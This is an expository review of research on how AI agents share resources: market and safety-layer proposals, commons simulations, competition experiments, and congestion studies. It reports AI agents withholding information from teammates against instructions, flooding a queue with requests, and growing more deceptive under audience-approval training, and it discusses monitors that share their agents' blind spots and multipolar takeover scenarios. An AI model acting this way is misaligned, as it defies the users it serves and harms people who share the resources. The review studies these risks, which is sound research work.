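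### Three proposals for AI agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect AI agents to form a vast, unplanned economy closely tied to the human one. They fear a repeat of the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in share prices, but with wider damage. They propose deliberately building a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets with controlled connections to the outside and possibly its own currency.

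In a market designed in advance, every user could receive the same budget, which their agents would use to bid for computing power, data and priority. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered a division fair if nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover money to their own. Equal budgets address the complaint that prices favour the rich, but Tomašev and colleagues admit that a more capable agent may still bid more cleverly.

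The scheme would require proof that each budget belongs to a different human being, which would also stop one user from posing as two bidders. It would need tamper-proof records, automated overseers that can freeze a transaction, and human experts for the hardest cases. Many companies and governments would also have to agree on the boundary, since no single actor controls how closely the two economies connect. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that reaching that agreement is itself a collective action problem. The whole scheme is untested, and they recommend pilots on something small, such as a university's power grid or the water supply of one farming district.

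Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply similar ideas to a larger danger in *Distributional AGI Safety*. Artificial general intelligence, a system that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a network of specialised agents that each lack that ability. The paper proposes four layers of defence: market design, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation.

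Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a toll on information. An agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. Under the toll, it would pay a high fee for an entry that is 95% redundant and a low one for something new and verifiable. But a second independent report of the same fact can be valuable, and they concede that each use would need its own way of estimating what information is worth. Hayek's objection applies fully here, because a formula sets the fee instead of bids.

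Agents would also deposit a bond before taking on risky work and lose it if an independent AI overseer found them malicious or negligent. Circuit breakers would slow or halt trading when activity surged. Agents wouldn't know the thresholds, so they couldn't deliberately stay just below them.

The case for layered safeguards depends on the layers failing independently. If each of four layers misses one attack in ten, and their misses are unrelated, only one attack in 10,000 gets through all four. But an overseer built on the same model as the agents it monitors may miss the same attacks they do, and far more could then get through. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures are not yet fully developed.

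Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) take a more practical approach in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an August report for the Australian government's industry department. They ask who has the authority to apply each control. One organisation may run all the agents, several may share a platform under agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority.

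Reid and colleagues list usage limits, prices or quotas, and circuit breakers as controls for a shared resource. They reject voluntary restraint because an organisation whose agents hold back will soon lose out to others whose agents do not. A platform can write limits into its terms and enforce them in software. On the open internet, however, nobody can compel anyone to join such a scheme, and no widely trusted body issues identities to agents, so an agent that breaks a rule can return under another name.

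The report leaves the choice of controls to each organisation and makes no policy recommendations. Several of the tools are already used elsewhere, such as circuit breakers on stock exchanges. But the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connect agents to one another by design, so there has been little chance to test the controls on the systems they are meant for.

Smaller tests show that some rules work much better than others. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) added five mechanisms, including payments, penalties and contracts, to 1,535 simple games played by six models. Without them, the models chose what was best for the players as a group 62% of the time. Contracts raised this by 3 percentage points, while a mediator raised it by 31. But the designer of a real market has to find someone able to enforce a contract, which an experimenter can simply declare binding.

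## Whether agents restrain themselves when they share a resource

Quotas, tolls and auctions would matter much less if agents limited their own use of a shared resource without them. More able agents might do this, since they can understand that ruining a shared lake or server would hurt their own users too. But some writers expect competition to eliminate restraint however able the agents are, because agents that hold back earn less than those that don't.

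### A lake with five fishing agents

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulation called GovSim. In its fishing game, five language-model agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, the simulation reveals the catches, and the agents talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, so the group can catch 50 tons a month, or 10 tons each, indefinitely. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the lake never recovers. A group survives if the lake lasts 12 months.

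Selfishness alone does not explain an early collapse in this game. An agent that trusts the other four to take 10 tons each could grab the remaining 60 in the first month, but it would then catch nothing for the rest of the year. If it also took 10 tons a month, it would catch 120 over the year. Emptying the lake gives an agent a larger total catch than a full year of restraint only if it waits until the eighth month or later. Before then, it has a reason to empty the lake only if it expects the others to overfish.

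Piatti and colleagues also described the game with sheep on a pasture and with factories polluting a river. They ran each version five times per model. Five models survived the full year in at least one run.

| Model | Lake | Pasture | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

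The three versions are mathematically equivalent, so a model that always preserved the lake but always exhausted the pasture had probably misinterpreted the pasture version. Most of the weaker models emptied the lake at the first harvest, before the agents had communicated.

Discussion helped the four most successful models limit overuse, which rose by 22% when Piatti and colleagues removed it. In most conversations, the agents had agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable catch. Such agreements were fragile, though. When a newcomer instructed to make money and ignore the lake's future joined four GPT-4o agents, survival across the three versions fell from 53% to 33%.

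Models that were better at calculating the sustainable catch also kept the resource alive for longer. In another test, a sentence in every agent's memory warned that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. This added four months to the average survival time, and Claude 3 Haiku went from never keeping the lake alive for a year to always doing so. The idea came from moral philosophy, where people test an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit, so knowing that number may have helped them as much as the moral reasoning did.

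Agents that cannot talk to one another can still harvest more if they change how they reason. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Theory of Scene* that similar agents trying to predict one another all make the same prediction and respond to it in the same way. When each agent instead worked out a division of labour from the shared situation and its own public role, the total harvest in GovSim rose from 207 to 400.

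These results are consistent with the hope that more capable models show more restraint, at least up to the point where a model can work out how much fishing the lake can sustain. But GovSim's 2024 models are now very old, and later experiments distinguish between understanding a situation and being willing to cooperate in it.

### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studies agents that face no such dilemma. Ten agents running the same model hold different pieces of information, and each always has two tasks that require four pieces. An agent can request pieces, send copies of its own and submit finished tasks any number of times. Sending a piece carries no penalty, and the sender keeps it. Every agent is instructed to maximise the group's revenue. A simple program that requests everything it needs and answers every request completes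 about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time to find out why real models fell short. When requests are automatic, an agent only has to answer them, so a poor result suggests that it is unwilling to help. When answers are automatic, it only has to ask for the right pieces and submit its work, so a poor result suggests incompetence. The table gives each result as a share of the program's 204 tasks.

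| Model | Normal play | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

OpenAI's o3 could do the work but held back information. In 39% of its private notes, it wrote about withholding pieces or using them as leverage, and in one note it called a piece "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes.

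The paper's title is based on the contrast between o3 and the weaker o3-mini, which completed three times as many tasks as o3 in normal play. With automatic requests, both models did badly and the contrast disappeared. Across all eight models tested, a public ranking of general ability had almost no correlation with the results. So greater ability did not make these models cooperative, but the experiment gives little reason to think it made them less cooperative.

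An agent in this game gains nothing by either helping or withholding help, except that helping follows its instructions. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece sent nearly tripled o3's output, to about half the maximum. Some models' behaviour therefore seems to have depended on their own revenue, even though their instructions mentioned only the group's. If that happens when agents lose nothing by helping, telling them to be considerate is unlikely to be enough when restraint means giving something up.

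How a company trains its models may matter more to whether they cooperate than how capable they are. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that leading models had similar strategic skill but differed up to 48-fold in how often they cooperated. Four Anthropic models cooperated 69% to 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated 1.5% to 6.3% of the time. The provider explained more of the variation than size, reasoning ability or generation did.

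A model's behaviour also depends on how it has seen the others behave. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), three reasoning models cooperated about 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. Responding in kind is sensible between two players, but in a large anonymous group an agent cannot direct its response at whoever misbehaved. More memory does not always help. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested models on the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player social dilemma. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it could see one past round but only 25% when it could see 80. Three other models almost always cooperated, however many past rounds they could see.

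### A fair share at any risk

An agent that always cooperates may simply have a habit of doing so. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, using a game about preventing a disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 into a shared fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, the disaster destroys all their savings with probability *p*.

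If the players split the target equally, each pays 20 and keeps 20. If nobody pays, each can expect to keep 40(1 − *p*). These amounts are equal when *p* is one half, so on average the group does better by paying when the risk is above one half and by keeping its money when the risk is below it.

Four of the five models paid about 20 units at every level of risk above zero. GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing at zero risk, but the other four still paid. At zero risk a payment only wastes the player's money, so neither caution nor concern for the group can explain it. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost stopped paying at zero risk when told in the prompt that only their own cash mattered. But they still paid about 20 units when the risk was 10%, where keeping the money would have left them with 36 on average.

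Caution could explain some of these payments, since a player who fears losing everything may prefer a guaranteed 20 units. But the payments left groups no margin for error, because Gemini's players paid exactly 2 units in almost every round and their fund reached exactly 120. Qwen3-235B usually paid 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. Groups made up only of Gemini players always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

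A group can therefore look cooperative in tests and still fail when one unfamiliar agent joins. Developers who test a model only against copies of itself would not detect this problem.

### Floods of requests

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports the most extreme case of overuse. Agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote background programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests.

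This is a more severe form of the problem with the shared online service, because asking more often raises an agent's own chance of getting the next free place without adding capacity. Anthropic does not report how many jobs the system could have accepted if the agents had taken turns, so the run shows how heavily agents can overuse a system, but not how much work they lost as a result. The company suggests a central forum where agents could agree on common practices, but says this would depend on their instructions and their willingness to collaborate.

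Writing such a program takes skill, and a less able agent might have submitted its job and waited. Ability can therefore make overuse worse when agents use it to get ahead in the queue.

Crawlers caused the same kind of trouble outside the laboratory when they overloaded code-hosting sites. In a March 2025 notice that Willis and colleagues cite, one of these sites, SourceHut, reported that crawlers were still flooding it with requests. The traffic resembled a deliberate attack, although nobody intended one. A crawler's owner bears little of the damage because, unlike the fishing agents, it has many other sites to turn to if one goes down. The notice is good evidence that such overloads happen, but we cannot judge from a few cases how common they are.

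### The argument that competition removes restraint

Suppose every delivery company gives its drivers long breaks. One company shortens them, delivers more cheaply and takes customers from the others, who have to do the same or go out of business. Once all of them have shortened the breaks, no company is ahead of the rest, and every driver is worse off. The blogger Scott Alexander called situations like this multipolar traps in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). People competing for one thing can get ahead by sacrificing something else they value, and those who refuse lose out to those who do it. The essay uses Moloch, an ancient god to whom people supposedly sacrificed their children, as a symbol of this process.

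Alexander's argument goes further than Hardin's. Hardin's herdsmen overgraze the pasture because each gains by it. Alexander adds that a herdsman who refuses out of conscience makes little difference in the long run, because he goes out of business and a less scrupulous one takes his place.

The conclusion depends on how much agents lose by restraining themselves and on how successful strategies spread. A company that treats its drivers well may keep better drivers and lose nothing. A company that loses a little by doing so may still survive for decades if its customers are loyal or its competitors are slow to copy one another. Researchers can test at least part of this in simulations by letting successful strategies spread and recording which ones remain.

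### 9,216 strategies written as code

Willis and colleagues ran such a simulation with strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They used the public goods game, the threshold game in which everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes, and a game about a common resource such as a forest. If everyone takes a modest share, the group harvests half the trees and they grow back completely. If everyone takes twice as much, the forest disappears in a single round and never recovers.

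Each model first described a strategy in words and then translated it into a program that would play the game. Developers could inspect the program before anyone used it. Half the prompts asked for a cooperative strategy, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and the other half used words such as "selfish" or "opportunistic". There were 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, making 9,216 programs in total. A game lasted 20 rounds, and a program could see how many others had cooperated in each past round but not which ones.

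One typical selfish program from GPT-5.4 Mini contributes nothing in the first round of the public goods game. It contributes later only if at least half the others have done so for two rounds running, and it withholds permanently after two consecutive rounds in which fewer than half contributed. In a group of copies of this program, none of them contributes in the first round, so none ever does.

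Willis and colleagues then mixed each model's cooperative and selfish programs in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. In the public goods game, Gemini's groups did well even when every program was selfish, because many of its selfish programs began by contributing. GPT's selfish groups got nearly the worst possible result.

The models ranked differently in the forest game. With 64 agents, even groups made up entirely of Gemini's cooperative programs achieved only half of what was possible, while cooperative programs from the other two models did well at every group size. A developer who tested only small groups, or only one game, could easily pick the wrong model.

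### Which strategies people copy

To add competition, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude for their assistant. The assistants played in randomly drawn groups of either 4 or 64. Each user then compared results with one other user picked at random and might copy that peer's model and attitude. The chance of copying was

$$P(\text{copy}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(\pi_{\text{peer}} - \pi_{\text{own}})}},$$

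where the π terms are the two users' payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly payoffs influence the choice.

This formula traces an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. In the main experiment β was 1, so a user copied a peer who had earned the same amount half the time, and a peer who had earned a tenth of the scale more only 52.5% of the time. Even so, if selfish users always stayed a tenth ahead, they would grow from 1% of the population to 99% in about 180 generations. The simulation ran for 2,000 generations, with a few random changes of model or attitude in each.

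The table shows the average result at the end of 100 runs. Welfare is the players' total payoff, scaled so that 0% is the worst total possible in that game and 100% is the best.

| Game | Cooperative users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Cooperative users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Threshold | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
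| Forest | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the groups of 64, selfish users took over and almost all the benefits of cooperation disappeared. Even the 23% in the threshold game is no sign of success, since a group in which nobody ever contributed would score about 24%. (The worst total comes from narrowly missing the threshold, when many have paid for nothing.)

This strongly supports Alexander for large groups. But part of the effect of group size comes from the payoffs, because a contributor to the public goods game gets back a smaller share in a larger group. Many real resources work this way, but a service that adds capacity with every new member might not.

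The results for small groups are harder to interpret. Willis and colleagues think cooperation survived because some groups of four happen to contain only cooperative users, who then do well enough that others copy them. Yet having each user play 16 games instead of 4, which should even out this luck, hardly changed the results. Weak imitation may partly explain why cooperation survived, since raising β to 4 reduced the share of cooperative users in small public goods groups from 40% to 18%.

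However, a selfish prompt does not always produce a greedy agent. With β at 4, only 12% of users in the small forest groups still had a cooperative prompt, yet welfare rose to 94%. Most users had switched to Gemini's selfish programs, which leave enough trees standing when the group is small.

These results depend on conditions that make restraint unusually difficult. The agents were anonymous and could not talk, and GovSim showed how much talking can help. The models were small and ran at low reasoning effort. The groups of 256 appeared only in the earlier tests without imitation. The users cared only about payoffs, so none stayed with a familiar brand or disliked having a selfish assistant. Willis and colleagues present the results as a warning about risks, not a prediction.

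### Who competes with whom

Huynh and colleagues found that selection can also favour the agent that contributes its share. They used the payoffs from their disaster game to calculate which models would spread if agents copied more successful ones. But in a population of just six, all playing in one group, Qwen won while contributing less than its partners. At a 90% risk of catastrophe, groups chosen by this process reached their target 47% of the time, against 76% for groups chosen at random.

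When the population grew to 30, still playing in groups of six, Gemini's exact fair share won at moderate and high risk. This is compatible with Willis and colleagues' finding that outcomes worsened as more agents shared one resource, because Huynh and colleagues kept group size fixed and increased the number of separate groups in which an agent can find somebody to copy.

Members of a group share the same fund and the same risk, so whoever pays less ends up with more than its partners. If agents can copy only their partners, the low payer always looks like the one to copy. With many groups, agents can also compare themselves with members of groups that avoided the catastrophe, who may be richer than even the most successful free rider in a ruined group. Huynh and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Luis Celiktemel and colleagues, in which prompts became uncooperative when individuals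 competed but stayed cooperative when groups competed.

The fair share did not win when payoffs had only a weak influence on copying, and the outcome could change when one of the five models was missing from the competition. At low risk, Qwen won in both populations. Even so, the results show that competition need not favour the least restrained agent, and that the outcome depends on which agents compete with each other.

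### Training models to win customers

Competition can also change the models themselves, if companies train them on whatever customers respond to. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between pairs of messages, and training then made the models more likely to write messages like the winners. Neither the prompts nor the training included instructions to be dishonest.

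After one form of training, Llama's sales pitches beat those of its untrained version 55.9% of the time, while the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. Real people also preferred the trained model's pitches, in 56% of comparisons. On social media, training raised Qwen's rate of disinformation from 1.66% to 4.79%. El and Zou measured ten combinations of model and harm, and nine got worse with training. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

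The abstract makes winning and lying look more closely connected than they are. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% increase in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain increased deception by 5.7%. In Qwen, the same method increased misrepresentation by more than half, from 0.91% to 1.43%, while success in sales hardly changed.

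El and Zou therefore give good evidence that training on an audience's approval can make a model less honest without anyone intending it. Their evidence that honest competitors must lose is weaker, because the simulated customers judged only the text of a pitch and never received the product, so they never found out that a claim was false. A real shop may lose customers who feel cheated, but this won't protect buyers who can't tell that they were misled, or voters who never check.

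### From traders to whole societies

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, applied the argument to the survival of humanity in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He told several stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person or machine is the cause. In one, automated companies trade mainly with one another and form a network that needs nothing from anyone outside it. The process hardly depends on who fills which role, so if one company refuses to automate, another takes its place and the network continues much as before.

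Critics of Critch asked where the harm comes from if each company's AI serves its owners faithfully. Such a company could automate as fully and compete as well as any other, and its owners could spend the profits however they liked. Competition would then determine how companies produce things without taking control from their owners. This is a strong reply for shareholders, but it offers little to people who own no shares or who live with a factory's pollution.

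In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the point about people without shares, arguing that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well because they could not function without them. Companies need workers, who then have wages to spend, and governments need taxpayers. If AI can do the work more cheaply, a company that keeps people in charge will fall behind one that does not, and wages will decline. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

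People who noticed this happening could try to stop it by law, much as a law on drivers' breaks would end the race among delivery companies. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that the companies with the most to gain from automation would use their growing wealth to influence those laws and public opinion. They also doubt that keeping each AI system loyal to its designers would be enough, since the pressure comes from competition between organisations.

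*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of this kind take uninterrupted AI progress for granted. AI has kept improving quickly since Kulveit and colleagues wrote, so the assumption has held up so far. The claim that companies that fall behind will disappear seems harder to justify. In the simulations by Willis and colleagues, nothing slows the spread of a more profitable assistant. Real companies have patents, regulators, loyal customers and owners with other priorities, and how long these can protect a more restrained company depends on the size of its disadvantage. A firm whose human managers raise its costs by 2% might last for generations, but one that takes a week over decisions its rivals make in a minute probably would not.

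## Whether a crowd of similar agents can correct itself

Competition can put agents that show restraint at a disadvantage, but fixing a badly balanced road network or pair of servers requires no sacrifice. Any agent that moves from the crowded option to the empty one benefits and also relieves those left behind. The crowd can correct itself this way only if some agents move while others stay. If they all reason alike, they all move together or all stay put.

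### The El Farol bar

The economist W. Brian Arthur turned this difficulty into a puzzle about El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe with Irish music on Thursday nights. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994), 100 people decide each week whether to go. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 turn up. They can't consult one another, and they know only how many people came in past weeks.

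A forecast of attendance at El Farol will be wrong if everybody believes it. "If all believe few will go, all will go", Arthur wrote, and if all believe the bar will be packed, it will be empty. The unionists' belief about strikebreakers, by contrast, produced evidence that supported it.

Arthur simulated people who rely on rules of thumb. He wrote several dozen forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the same as five weeks ago", and gave each person a random handful. Each person then followed whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far. If 35 people came last week and 76 came five weeks ago, a person using last week's figure goes out, while a person using the older figure stays at home.

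Average attendance always settled at 60. Suppose most people's rules forecast a crowd for a while, so that only 30 turn up. People then begin to trust rules that forecast about 30, and more of them go. Regular cycles disappear too, because people who notice that every third week is busy avoid that week. Individuals kept switching rules throughout the simulation, but at any time about 40% expected more than 60 people and 60% expected fewer.

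The average of 60 depends on people having different rules, and even then some nights are too crowded. Arthur pointed out that if every rule forecast fewer than 60, all 100 would go every week. He left it to the reader to work out what happens if everybody has the same set of rules. In that case they all find the same rule most accurate and follow it, so either all 100 go or nobody does.

In 1997 Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang generalised the bar problem as the Minority Game, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *The El Farol Bar Problem*. Players repeatedly choose between two sides, and those on the less popular side win. Wong, Lim and Gao found in *Effects of Diversity on Multi-agent Systems* that giving players of such games different initial preferences among their strategies made the group's behaviour less maladaptive.

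### Acting on old news

Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg had already encountered the same problem among computer programs. From 1988 they studied what they called computational ecosystems, large networks in which programs choose resources for themselves using incomplete and outdated information.

An invented example shows why old information matters. A large number of programs run on two identical servers, A and B, with 60% on A. Every hour, a fifth of the programs choose again and pick whichever server looks emptier. If they can see the current load, A's share drops to 48%, rises to 58%, and then stays within a few points of half. If their information is two hours old, A's share falls to 48%, 38% and then 31% before the information shows that A is emptier. Programs then move back to A and keep doing so after it passes half, until it holds 72%, and the share continues to swing back and forth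 indefinitely.

Huberman and Hogg's equation describes the same process in continuous time. As Youssefmir and Huberman (1995), in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, restate it, the share *f* of agents using the first of two resources changes at the rate

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \alpha\,\Big[\rho\big(f(t-\tau)\big) - f(t)\Big].$$

Here α is how often an agent reconsiders, τ is the age of its information, and ρ is the probability that an agent that reconsiders will choose the first resource. The share is steady when ρ equals *f*, because agents then join the resource as fast as they leave it. Agents also misjudge payoffs by random amounts with a standard deviation of σ, which gives

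$$\rho(f) = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 + \operatorname{erf}\left(\frac{G_1(f) - G_2(1-f)}{2\sigma}\right)\right],$$

where *G*<sub>1</sub> and *G*<sub>2</sub> are the payoffs from the two resources, and erf is a standard S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. When σ is small, even a slight difference in payoff sends almost every agent to the better resource. When it is large, they choose nearly at random.

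On the AI commuters' two roads, a trip lasts 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the road's share of the traffic. Suppose drivers reconsider once a day on average and misjudge each road by about 20 minutes. A small imbalance then dies out only if their information is less than about a day old; otherwise it grows into a lasting swing. More accurate drivers are more prone to these swings because they respond more sharply to outdated figures, so they need fresher ones to avoid overshooting. If their errors exceed about 45 minutes, drivers respond so weakly that no delay can cause a lasting swing.

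Jeffrey Kephart joined Hogg and Huberman in 1989 to check the equation against simulated agents, and the simulations matched it, according to *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013). Delay can also produce chaos, in which behaviour follows exact rules but never repeats, and tiny differences grow until the behaviour can't be predicted. In one of Youssefmir and Huberman's examples, the first resource becomes more useful as agents join it, until about two thirds of them are using it, and less useful after that. The balance point is at about three quarters, but when agents act on old information, the share using the resource swings erratically around that point.

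In *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991), Hogg and Huberman let agents change how they used information as well as which resource they chose. More agents adopted the methods that earned higher rewards, and fewer used the others. The nearly uniform population became diverse, and its chaotic behaviour settled into a stable balance.

Youssefmir and Huberman illustrate this with 100 strategies that differ only in the age of the information they use, from 5 to 45 units of time. At the start, 99% of agents use the newest information. Agents can gain by using older information, because if the load rises and falls every 20 units, information from 20 units ago describes the present quite well. Agents who use it move to the emptier resource at the right moment, and others copy them. Once enough agents are responding to different moments in the past, their moves largely cancel out.

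In simulations with 5,000 agents, the correction was not permanent. When the load is balanced, all the strategies earn about the same, so the mix of strategies drifts at random, and occasionally too many agents react alike. The load then swings sharply until copying restores the balance. When agents changed strategy more often, the balance returned sooner but also broke down more often.

Diversity may also have a drawback. Thomas and Sycara (1998), in *Heterogeneity, stability, and efficiency in distributed systems*, compared two ways of adding it. Giving agents different preferences among resources moves the balance point away from the optimum, but giving them different switching costs leaves it where it was. Agents with different switching costs leave a crowded resource a few at a time, and once the load is even, none of them has a reason to move.

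### Fifty commuters and four messages

The 50 commuters in the September 2026 road experiment were all copies of GPT-5.4 Mini, running without extended reasoning. Ezaki and colleagues tested two morning messages besides the tip and the warning.

| Morning message | Agents choosing the road that was emptier the day before | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times | 69% | 71 minutes |
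| The name of the emptier road | 54% | 64 minutes |
| The name of the emptier road, with a warning that others may switch to it | 4% | 95 minutes |

An even split takes 60 minutes, so the best message sends about half the agents each way. Agents that received no message overshot as Huberman and Hogg described. In one run, the agents split 29 to 21. The next day, all 29 agents on the slower road switched and 19 of the other 21 stayed, so the split became 2 to 48. When agents received the warning, almost nobody moved, but the trip took about as long.

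Unlike drivers in Braess's paradox, each agent on the jammed road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, so this was a correlated error and not an equilibrium. The agents also had feedback, since each could see its own last five trips. In groups of 20, the few that tried the emptier road had a quick journey, yet all of them went back to the crowded road the next day. In one run that Ezaki and colleagues analysed, 89% of the reasons agents gave mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. The agents kept expecting others to rush to the empty road, but this never happened.

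Adding the previous day's travel times to the warning cut the average trip from 95 to 86 minutes, but adding them to the plain tip raised it from 64 to 80, because too many agents then followed the tip. When the researchers replaced the warning with travel times halfway through a run, nearly everyone changed roads the next morning and jammed the other one. Within a few days the average trip fell to around 70 minutes. The jam therefore depended on the message the agents were receiving rather than on a habit they couldn't break.

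Giving agents different messages worked better than giving them all more information. About 70% of agents that saw only travel times took the emptier road, compared with 4% of those that got the warning, so a group should split almost evenly if 30% of its agents get the warning. In groups of 20, the trip took 71 minutes when every agent saw only travel times, 65 minutes when five got the warning instead, and 95 minutes when all 20 did.

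Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did not lock onto one road, and the warning added only about 3 and 5 minutes to their respective trips. Letting GPT-5.4 Mini reason before choosing also prevented the lock-in, and the trip under the warning took 70 to 75 minutes. Reasoning had the opposite effect on the newer GPT-6 Luna, which avoided the lock-in without reasoning but jammed one road in all ten runs at its default reasoning setting, even when it received the tip with no warning. An agent that reasons more about what others will do can decide against an empty road without being warned. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they told every agent to consider how others might react.

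### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 480 people, who could earn a bonus for shorter trips. Half of them played in 12 all-human groups of 20. Their trips averaged about 62 minutes whether they saw travel times or the tip with its warning, the same as if they had tossed coins. GPT groups of that size averaged 73 minutes with travel times and 96 with the tip and warning. The comparison is rough because the people and the agents played at different times and with different incentives, but the gap under the warning is very large.

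The people may have done better mainly because they responded differently to the tip, which brought the group close to the right split without anyone having to work it out. Under the warning, some people regularly followed the tip and others regularly avoided it throughout the session. Only 11 of 120 people followed the tip less than a tenth of the time, compared with 98 of 100 agents.

The other 240 people shared their roads with GPT agents, and everyone received the tip with the warning.

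| Agents among the 20 commuters | People's average trip | Agents' average trip | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 minutes | 61.2 minutes | 61.3 minutes |
| 10 | 57.2 minutes | 66.5 minutes | 61.9 minutes |
| 15 | 43.5 minutes | 80.2 minutes | 71.0 minutes |

As the number of agents rose, people increasingly took the road the agents avoided. They did this with little idea of how many agents there were. Their guesses of the agents' share averaged between 63% and 69%, whether the true share was a quarter or three quarters. They had probably just noticed that one road was fast and stayed on it.

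In groups with ten agents, the people's choices almost completely made up for the agents' mistake. With 15 agents on one road, the people could not make up for it. Even if all five people take the other road, the agents' trip takes 80 minutes and the people's takes 40. An agent that switched roads alone would still have cut its trip from 80 minutes to 44.

A group's average can hide delays that fall on only some of its members. A group with ten agents averaged 61.9 minutes, which looks nearly perfect, but the agents' trips took over nine minutes longer than the people's. This harmed nobody in the experiment because the agents had no users waiting to arrive. If they had, users who delegated the choice would have lost time to people who chose for themselves.

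### Different numbers for identical agents

Synchronised moves appeared again in the November 2026 experiments with two servers, one with room for six jobs at a time and the other for two. In a preliminary test, Ezaki and colleagues gave 16 GPT-6 Luna agents one job each, kept both servers working, and showed every agent how many requests each server had just received. All 16 chose the larger server. The ten it rejected all went to the smaller one, and the eight rejected there all returned to the larger one. This happened in all 12 groups. When the researchers hid the request counts, rejected agents mostly tried the larger server again and the jobs finished sooner.

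The main test was the last-chance one, in which Claude Haiku 5.5 sent all nine jobs to the larger server. The agents had received identical text and could not see one another's choices, so they chose alike because each had the same strong tendency, not because they were following a crowd. If each agent had independently chosen the larger server with a probability of about 74%, an average of 7.4 jobs would have finished instead of six, without any communication.

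Telling the agents how many others were competing did not change Haiku's choices. Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a number between 0 and 1 without telling it what to do with the number. In some groups all nine agents had the same number, and in others each had a different one. The table shows the average number of jobs finished.

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
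|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The last two columns can be compared directly because the researchers used the same numbers in both and only distributed them differently. Sol chose the larger server about equally often either way. In a related test, it never chose the smaller server when Sol's number was below 0.7, but did so two thirds of the time when the number was higher. Whole groups that shared a number therefore exceeded 0.7 together, and some left the larger server nearly empty, whereas only a few agents exceeded it when their numbers differed.

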